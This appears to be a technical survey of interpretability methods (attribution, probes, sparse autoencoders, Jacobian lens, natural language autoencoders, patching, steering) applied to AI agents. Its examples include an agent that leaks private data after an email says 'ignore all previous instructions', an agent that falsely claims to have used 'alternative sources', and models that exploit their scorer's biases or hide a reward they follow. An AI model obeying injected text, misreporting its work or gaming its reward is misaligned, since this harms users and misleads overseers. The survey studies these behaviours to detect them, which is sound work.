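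In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, but the highlighting evidently depends on where the tunnel is. It faded when researchers moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, as the maps suggest, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel.

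The other two explanations concerned Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. One was that the agent might be using the displayed score as a guide to a memorised route, since the score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or resetting it now and then. The agent earned less reward, to varying degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but gave almost no indication of which changes would do the most harm. The other explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies. They found no substantial link between an enemy's saliency and its distance, either in 1,000 recorded frames or when they moved the enemies.

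These results count against the explanations more than the maps, since a map can be accurate for one frame and still be a poor guide to the next. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) did this with Pong. One version of the game had a second ball that earned nothing, and attribution scores suggested that agents trained on it had not learned to ignore that ball completely. The researchers then launched pairs of balls so far apart that the paddle could reach only one. The agents' choices matched the balls' relative attribution scores, and agents trained with the worthless ball still sometimes went for it.

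### What the sanity checks and theorems rule out

A saliency map can look right even when it has nothing to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

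Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same when the weights were random. They therefore can't be used to find out what a network has learned, at least on such tasks. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to the output of an edge detector, which finds the outlines in a picture without any network.

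The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network were given random weights, although its signed scores stopped correlating with the originals almost immediately. The formula multiplies by the input, so the image remains visible whatever the weights are. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

A map can pass these tests and still be incorrect, because they check only whether it depends on the weights and the training labels. Failing them is not always decisive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. Guided backpropagation also passed on tasks where each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

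*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what an input's score can reveal about how the output would respond if that input changed somewhat from its present value. The limit applies to integrated gradients, SHAP and every other method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

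The saturation example shows why it might not. Three functions can all go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2 but behave differently at x = 2. The first is f, which is flat there. The second is x/2, which is still rising. The third climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls back to 1. By completeness, the score is 1 in every case, so it cannot show whether a slightly larger x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The gradients at x = 2, which are 0, ½ and −1 respectively, do show this.

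The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the network's behaviour near an input, such as "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable network that fits. For any decision rule that uses only the attribution scores,

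specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof needs inputs that can vary continuously, a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models flexible enough to bend between the two. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough.

This is a worst-case result, so the scores could still be informative about the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The theorem does not apply to the gradient, which reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. The theorem is also consistent with completeness, which guarantees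 only that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times on altered inputs. In one example with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity to the inputs more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Applied to an agent, this is a behavioural experiment, and giving the agent a different input is a more reliable way to find out what it would do than consulting a complete and linear score.

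### Finding the source of an action in a transcript

The input to a language-model agent is usually a long transcript, and scoring it token by token is expensive and hard to read. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score whole steps first and then the sentences within the most important ones. They divide a run into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one observation or one action, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory or the output of a tool. They then reveal the run to the model one component at a time and record the log-probability of the action a that the agent eventually took:

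ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The gain gᵢ is the score of component i. Suppose the probability that the office agent searches the web is 2 per cent after the question, 4 per cent after the list of files, and 60 per cent after a retrieved note that the shared folder is rarely updated. The list's score is log 2, or 0.69, and the note's score is log 15, or 2.71, so the note gets most of the credit.

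This resembles a Shapley calculation that uses only the chronological order. If two steps matter only in combination, the later one gets all the credit. If a tool repeats something the user has already said, the user's message gets most of the credit.

Within a high-scoring component, Qian and colleagues give each sentence s the sum of two quantities, where C is the run up to and including that component:

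Drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | C)

Drop measures whether the sentence is necessary, and Hold measures whether it is sufficient. Adding the two scores cancels the terms for the full context, which leaves a comparison between the sentence on its own and the context without it.

They tried the method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, seven of which they designed. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had been worth buying, and the highest-scoring sentence in it was about earning $800 with the laptop. In another, an agent leaked private data after reading an email, and the highest-scoring sentence was the email's instruction to ignore all previous instructions. A third agent failed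 to find a report and wrote a training manual anyway, claiming to have used "alternative sources". The method traced the manual mainly to details in the user's request, which is good evidence that the claim was false.

In a numerical test, five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 93.75 per cent of the time, compared with 81.25 per cent for leaving out one sentence at a time. With eight runs, this is a small difference. The test also measures agreement with what readers find plausible, so a method that correctly identified a surprising cause would score lower.

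Finding the right component is harder. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the component score to a much larger set of about 1,350 runs, each with one component labelled as the root cause. A language model helped write the labels, and people reviewed them. The labelled component ranked first in 36.9 per cent of runs. The figure was 62.1 per cent when the agent was doing its assigned task, 34.1 per cent for unsafe actions and 15.4 per cent for refusals.

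An agent's action is hard to trace partly because it may have no single source. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that cancels a flight reservation. The agent cancels because the airline's policy allows it and the customer has confirmed, but it takes the reservation number from the customer's first request. The paper's method therefore starts from a specific question about the action, such as where the number came from. It contrasts the action with an alternative that lacks that detail, then uses gradients and the wording of the question to rank the earlier steps.

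The gradients come from small open-weight models that read the transcript afterwards, because the weights of the model that acted may be secret. Ranking the parts of a run takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while methods that remove or reveal parts of the transcript needed about 41 to 64 forward passes. A combination of three small models found the labelled source for 64.5 per cent of 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models asked directly, found it for 60.4 per cent.

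This success is odd if the aim is to explain what happened inside GPT-4.1. In a separate comparison on open-weight agents, some of the small models even ranked the sources better than the model that had acted. The small models probably succeed because the labels record where the information in an action came from, which a careful reader can often work out from the transcript. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they trace an action's basis in the visible history, not its cause inside the model. Testing whether a step changed what the agent did would require rerunning the agent from an edited transcript.

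### One score, several possible reasons

Suppose that deleting the name holidays.txt from the office agent's prompt lowers the probability of a web search from 60 per cent to 40 per cent. The name then has a score of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The network might have treated the file as out of date and needing a check, or it might have interpreted "holidays" as public holidays, which are easy to look up online. The score would be the same in both cases. Renaming the file office_closures_2026.txt might prevent the search in either case, but adding a note that someone updated holidays.txt this morning should prevent it only in the first.

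Access to the weights reduces the computation needed to get the scores, but it does not solve this problem. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores, however differently they compute it. They consider this desirable because the scores are supposed to be about the inputs. Integrated gradients therefore cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs, even though calculating the gradients normally involves going through the whole network, so the scores are not evidence about the mechanism. The same method can score internal features instead of inputs, but those scores mean little until someone has worked out what the features represent.

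## What does the agent represent between input and action?

Attribution scores did not show how the office agent's network interpreted the name holidays.txt. If the network formed an interpretation, the evidence is in the activations between the prompt and the tool call. A linear probe turns the activation vector h at one token position and layer into the probability of one property, and a sparse autoencoder turns it into a list of active features. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens produce ranked lists of words, and a natural language autoencoder produces a few paragraphs of English.

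### Linear probes

To build a probe for "the file is out of date", a researcher might write 2,000 prompts, half with an old file and half with a current one, and record the activation vector at the last position of each. The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w has one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training leaves the agent's network alone and adjusts only w and b, so that p is high for old files and low for current ones. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p over the prompts with old files and −log(1 − p) over the others.

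Only the probe's accuracy on prompts kept out of training counts. If h has 4,096 entries, the probe has more adjustable weights than training examples, and it could almost always fit those 2,000 prompts perfectly even if the researcher had assigned the labels at random. Accuracy on held-out prompts can also mislead if something else always accompanies the property, as the coin accompanied the end of the level in CoinRun. If every old file had a year in its name, the probe may have learned to detect years. The held-out prompts should therefore include old files without a year in the name, and new files with one.

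A probe is also worth comparing with simply asking the model. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking is a reasonable baseline when computing time is not a concern, but probes can do substantially better with enough training data.

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the network may not use the information the probe finds. Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ for the age of the file and h₂ for the day of the week, and later layers compute the logit for searching as 2h₁. A probe could read the day perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ would not change the action. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which directions in the activation the later layers use.

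### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

A probe finds only what a researcher has thought to look for. Labeling the network's units one by one is an alternative, but only some units have a clear meaning. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* notes that interpretable features are typically combinations of a very large number of neurons.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

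d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If only the second feature is active, with strength 1, then h = d₂. The dot products of h with the three directions are −½, 1 and −½. Setting negative numbers to zero leaves 0, 1 and 0, which are the features' true strengths. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, then h = d₁ + d₂ and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at a time.

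A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from a large collection of activations, without labels. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training keeps these columns at a fixed length, because lengthening them and shrinking the strengths would otherwise avoid the penalty. In the example above, an encoder and decoder built from d₁, d₂ and d₃ rebuild h = d₂ exactly, with one active feature, but rebuild d₁ + d₂ at only half its length.

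The output is a list of entries such as "feature 20,117 has strength 3.2". To work out what feature 20,117 means, a person or a language model usually reads the passages where it is most active and writes a label. The label can be wrong, as with the translation unit that might have stood for "doctor" or "male". The list may also omit something important, because the features account only for ĥ and not for the remainder, h − ĥ.

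### Reading activations as words

The logit lens applies the model's unembedding matrix, W_U, early, to the residual stream after layer l:

softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is what the model would output if the later layers added nothing to the stream. This method takes almost no compute and often works in the last part of the network. It works poorly in earlier layers, where the model may encode a concept in a direction that later layers convert into a different direction.

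The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for this translation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute one matrix for each layer:

J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

Each entry of the matrix inside the brackets is the gradient of one number in the final residual stream, at position t′, with respect to one number at layer l and position t. E is an average over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, "final" means the layer before last, because including the last one sometimes added noise.) The readout is

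lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Suppose a middle layer encodes "spider" as (1, 0), later layers add the first number to the second, and the unembedding uses the second number as the score for "spider". The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 at the middle layer. J_l has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) because of the addition in later layers, so J_l h_l = (1, 1) and, ignoring the rescaling, the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 1.

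The average matters because the same activation has different effects in different contexts. A direction for "spider" may make "8" more likely in a question about legs and "silk" more likely in a sentence about webs. Averaging over many unrelated texts weakens these context-specific effects and preserves the direction's general tendency to make the model say "spider", now or later. The tuned lens, an older method, trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that its output tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps.

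*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher.

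### Do the words correspond to silent reasoning?

When we already know the answer, we are easily convinced by a list containing "spider", so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing these internal words changes what the model does. Each token has a J-lens vector, its row of the matrix W_U J_l. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measured how much of each vector the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. When the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the swap changed the answer from 8 to 6.

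On 50 factual questions with one unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the intermediate, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8".

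Another experiment is closer to an agent's decision. The prompt gave a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and described the latest outcome as making the model either happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and answer with a single letter. Each version named both strategies, but at the end of the prompt the J-lens listed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these representations between the two versions reversed the choice in both.

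The words can also appear in the order of the steps needed to reach an answer. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 in later layers and then 49.

The method also let the researchers test how much of a probe's direction the network uses. For 90 two-step questions, they built a probe for each unspoken intermediate concept from differences in average activations, then split its direction into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-lens part at its original value. The answer therefore depended mainly on a small part of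 the probe's direction.

Even a J-lens word may have no effect on the model's current task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and replaced the J-lens word for each passage's language with another, for example "Spanish" with "French". When the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, the answer changed to match the new word. When the task was to continue the passage, the model carried on in Spanish, although "Spanish" had been just as visible in the readout as in the other tasks.

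The J-lens can also fail to show information that the network has, so an empty readout is not evidence that the information is absent. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a passage with line breaks in about the right places, which requires some record of line length. The J-lens showed almost no numbers during this task, but they appeared when the researchers asked the model for the length.

Gurnee and colleagues list several other limits:

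- The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "blackmail" as the fragment "black".
- The readout is an unordered collection. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be present, but the list does not show how the model relates them.
- Readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either.

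The researchers have tried to extend the method to longer expressions. One version averages activations from passages that lead up to a given word, but it needs a list of words in advance and sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead uses a frozen copy of the model to derive a direction from the text of each candidate phrase.

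### Outside tests of the Jacobian lens

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, to review the work. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that he and two colleagues reproduced several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 text sequences to compute the lens. He found the experiment with repeated and switched choices particularly convincing because he could think of no good alternative explanation. But swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate on some of the factual questions he examined in Qwen, so the argument from earlier layers may not hold for every model or question.

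Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and thinks it is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. A commenter on the review had tested whether the lens could detect hints that a model followed without saying so. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that used only word frequencies, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

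*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports more negative results. In this much smaller and older model, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and increasing the number of sequences from 30 to 150 made little difference. This alone is weak evidence against the method, since Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the output through most of the network. But on GPT-2, the J-lens also did worse on a task where its theory predicts it should do better. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and do not know how well their findings apply to small ones.

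Two mathematical studies help explain what the average captures. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that in several open models, the J-lens is better than other linear methods at identifying features that change slowly over the text and affect the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that most of the signal comes from a small share of position pairs, while the others act as noise, and proposes averaging only over the pairs with the strongest effects.

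### Turning an activation into a description

A natural language autoencoder can produce a sentence such as "the file is old, so check the web", which a list of single words could not easily express. The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in May, uses two language models. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

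Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the training signal is the reconstruction error,

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with a lower error more likely. When the researchers tried this without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. A further penalty during training keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this readable style.

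The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. Initial training on summaries typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers checked whether the descriptions also became more informative, using five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores generally improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that could read the original text would probably score highly on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing stages of training but do not show that the descriptions add anything to the text.

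The descriptions seem to carry information through the ordinary meaning of their words, rather than through a private code developed by the two models. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

Editing a description tests its content more directly. In one experiment, the system prompt described a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit did not name any number. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce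 it through Anthropic's public interface.

### How much of the description is true?

The descriptions often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more reliable about a text's theme than about names and quotations. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

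*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A second language model, given only the autoencoders' descriptions, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Yet the text did not support, or contradicted, between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the descriptions. For a passage that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one autoencoder's description correctly conveyed that the subject was someone's real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

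These percentages do not measure how often a description is wrong about the network. If a model has planned a rhyme, a description that mentions it may be correct even though the text so far does not support it. But a reader usually cannot check such a claim, and the frequent errors in claims that can be checked are a reason for caution about the rest.

Lek and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders on three open models, following Anthropic's method, and found that unsupported claims in the descriptions increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved.

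Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is a problem with the training objective, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing it correctly. For example, a verbalizer could write "cat" for every activation about dogs and "dog" for every activation about cats, and a reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap and rebuild both perfectly. Translating the descriptions into French would not expose the error, since "chat" and "chien" would be swapped too. The initial training on summaries makes such a wholesale swap unlikely, but the reconstruction score does not prevent it.

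The score can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor's best guess is still the average, which is zero, so its expected error doesn't change. Lek and colleagues therefore gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and had it remove the noise. Ruling out east and west then reduces the expected error. Across three models, this change kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

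In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims directly. Fifty extra training steps with this reward substantially reduced false claims, but the descriptions became vague when they used it throughout training.

The descriptions can also contain information that a model fails to report. Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author more accurately with descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than with the text itself, for almost every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen in either case, using only the text. So the descriptions revealed something that Qwen would not or could not say about the text, but a more capable model could have found it without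 them.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that had each received extra training to conceal a particular word that was not in the text. Descriptions of how each model's activations differed from the original model's recovered the word in most cases, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on the original.

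### Cost, coverage and prior hypotheses

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss | Needs a hypothesis first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | Anything nobody asked about | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training a large dictionary, then labelling its features | Rare concepts and whatever the reconstruction omits | No |
| Logit lens | Almost none | Most content of early and middle layers | No |
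| Jacobian lens | One set of derivatives per model | Concepts without a one-token name | No |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training two language models, then about 500 tokens of text per activation | Anything that does little to improve reconstruction | No |

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Nanda's group computed a rough Jacobian lens for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four text sequences and eight graphics processors. After that, each readout takes little more than a matrix multiplication, and *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring a small set of words added almost no overhead to running a small model. Reinforcement learning for a natural language autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on sixteen processors. Describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, a length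 that many agents' transcripts exceed.

How much of the activation each method captures is harder to compare. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 J-lens vectors, the number typically active, account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders are designed to reconstruct the whole activation, but they can still miss the concept an investigator needs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, their sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the biases, but none for the idea of exploiting biases. The text produced by the natural language autoencoder did mention that idea.

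A tool that needs no hypothesis is most useful early in an investigation, when researchers don't yet know what to look for. If the J-lens listed "old" and "check" just before the office agent searched the web, a researcher could train a probe for out-of-date files and test it on new prompts. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders this way in its audits, including to look for signs that a model was aware of being tested but didn't say so.

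It is less clear that reading activations helps to predict behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. In some versions of the test, Claude could also make five queries to a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three tools improved predictions compared with reading the transcript alone, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' outputs almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

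## How is an internal state shown to cause an action?

An internal state causes an action if the agent would have acted differently had that state been different and everything before it the same. Reading the state, for example with a probe, cannot establish this because it shows only whether the state carries certain information. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information in its task, and the state could misrepresent the thing.

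*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a language model with an added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the gender from this neuron without error, but changing the neuron's value has no effect on the model's output.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a state to see whether the behaviour persists. The crudest version sets activations to zero. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, did this to blocks of neighbouring units in agents that had learned to balance a pole on a cart or to swing a pole upright, then let each agent play an episode. Ablating 30 per cent of the first layer usually impaired the swing-up agents but made no difference to the balancing agent. A few ablations improved the score. They suggest that some units are redundant or unused, and that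 others compete.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement. If a unit's value is always near 5, setting it to 0 puts the network in a state it never normally reaches, and the damage may say little about what the unit contributes. Mean ablation uses the unit's average value instead. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, define the effect of mean-ablating a feature with direction d as

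ΔL = L(a·d ← ā·d) − L(a·d)

where a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and L is minus the log-probability of the text the model wrote. If ΔL is positive, the text becomes less likely without the feature. Their sparse autoencoders typically have two million features, and each would need its own run, so they estimate the change from the gradient g of L:

ΔL ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

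If g·d is −2 and the feature is 0.5 above its average, the estimate is 1, so the text would be about 2.7 times less likely without the feature. A feature at its average strength scores 0, even if switching it on would strongly influence the text. The estimate is poor when the output has levelled off, for the same reason input gradients are.

### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the one from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the new one. If the model answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

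For the office agent, let action A be opening the file, and measure the agent's preference as the logit for opening it minus the logit for searching the web. In the clean run, the prompt mentions that someone updated holidays.txt this morning, and the agent favours opening it by 3.0. In the corrupted run the prompt gives an old date instead, and the preference is −1.0. The researcher now repeats the corrupted run with one activation vector copied from the clean run, and the preference becomes 2.0. The patch has restored

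(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 75%

of the effect. The percentage depends on the scale. If these are the only two actions, the probabilities of opening the file are 95, 27 and 88 per cent in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, and by that measure the patch restores about 90 per cent. Makelov and colleagues prefer logits to counting how often the answer flips, because several components often share a job. A patch that removes half of a preference may never flip the answer alone, although three such patches together would.

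A restored share of 75 per cent doesn't mean that the component does three quarters of the work. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to bring the action back. Copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary for the action. Suppose components a and b both register that the file is current:

| What opening the file requires | Clean a copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted a copied into the clean run |
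|---|---|---|
| Either a or b | −1.0 becomes 3.0, so a is sufficient | 3.0 stays 3.0, so a is not necessary |
| Both a and b | −1.0 stays −1.0, so a is not sufficient | 3.0 becomes −1.0, so a is necessary |

A researcher who ran only one of these tests would miss component a in one of the two cases. Results were similarly mixed for the tool-call direction that Gong and colleagues found. Adding it was enough to produce tool calls in short prompts, but removing it did not prevent most tool calls in long runs.

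Path patching tests a single connection between components. Suppose head S has an output s of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later head R copies s, and the agent's preference is s + 2r, where r is R's output. Changing s to 0 everywhere in the clean run lowers the preference from 3 to 0. Changing it only in R's input lowers the preference from 3 to 1, so two thirds of the effect passes through R. Researchers can change R's input alone because a transformer's residual stream is a sum, so they can subtract S's original output from that input and add the replacement.

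### Steering

Steering adds a multiple α of a chosen direction d to the activations h, giving h′ = h + αd. Researchers use a positive α to test whether more of a feature is enough to produce a behaviour, and a negative α to test whether the behaviour persists when the feature is suppressed.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI used steering to check their attribution scores. They studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after being trained to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of completions, one misaligned and one acceptable for each prompt, and selected the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model and added it to a well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the results. More of these features changed the behaviour than did the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two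 models, so a large difference in activation is a weaker guide to causes than a large difference in attribution. They also steered with random features to show how much change any direction would produce.

Steering with the strongest feature, which is most active on heated political argument, increased misalignment by 53 per cent. But strong enough steering can produce a behaviour through a direction that was inactive when the model misbehaved on its own. Successful steering shows that a feature can cause an action. Attributing a past action to that feature also requires showing that it was active at the time. Many features have little effect when used for steering, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will work.

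### Why a harmful framing produced wrong answers

An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) combined several of these methods. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without the statements. With them, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, which is close to guessing. A model that reliably withheld the right answer would score near zero.

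The wrong letters alone could not show where in the network the error arose, so the researchers compared three explanations.

If the framing changed which answer the model took to be true, a feature that normally marks the correct option should have been stronger on the incorrect one. The feature's total activation fell, but it remained stronger on the correct option in 93 per cent of cases. The model's belief therefore probably did not change for most questions, provided that the feature's label is right.

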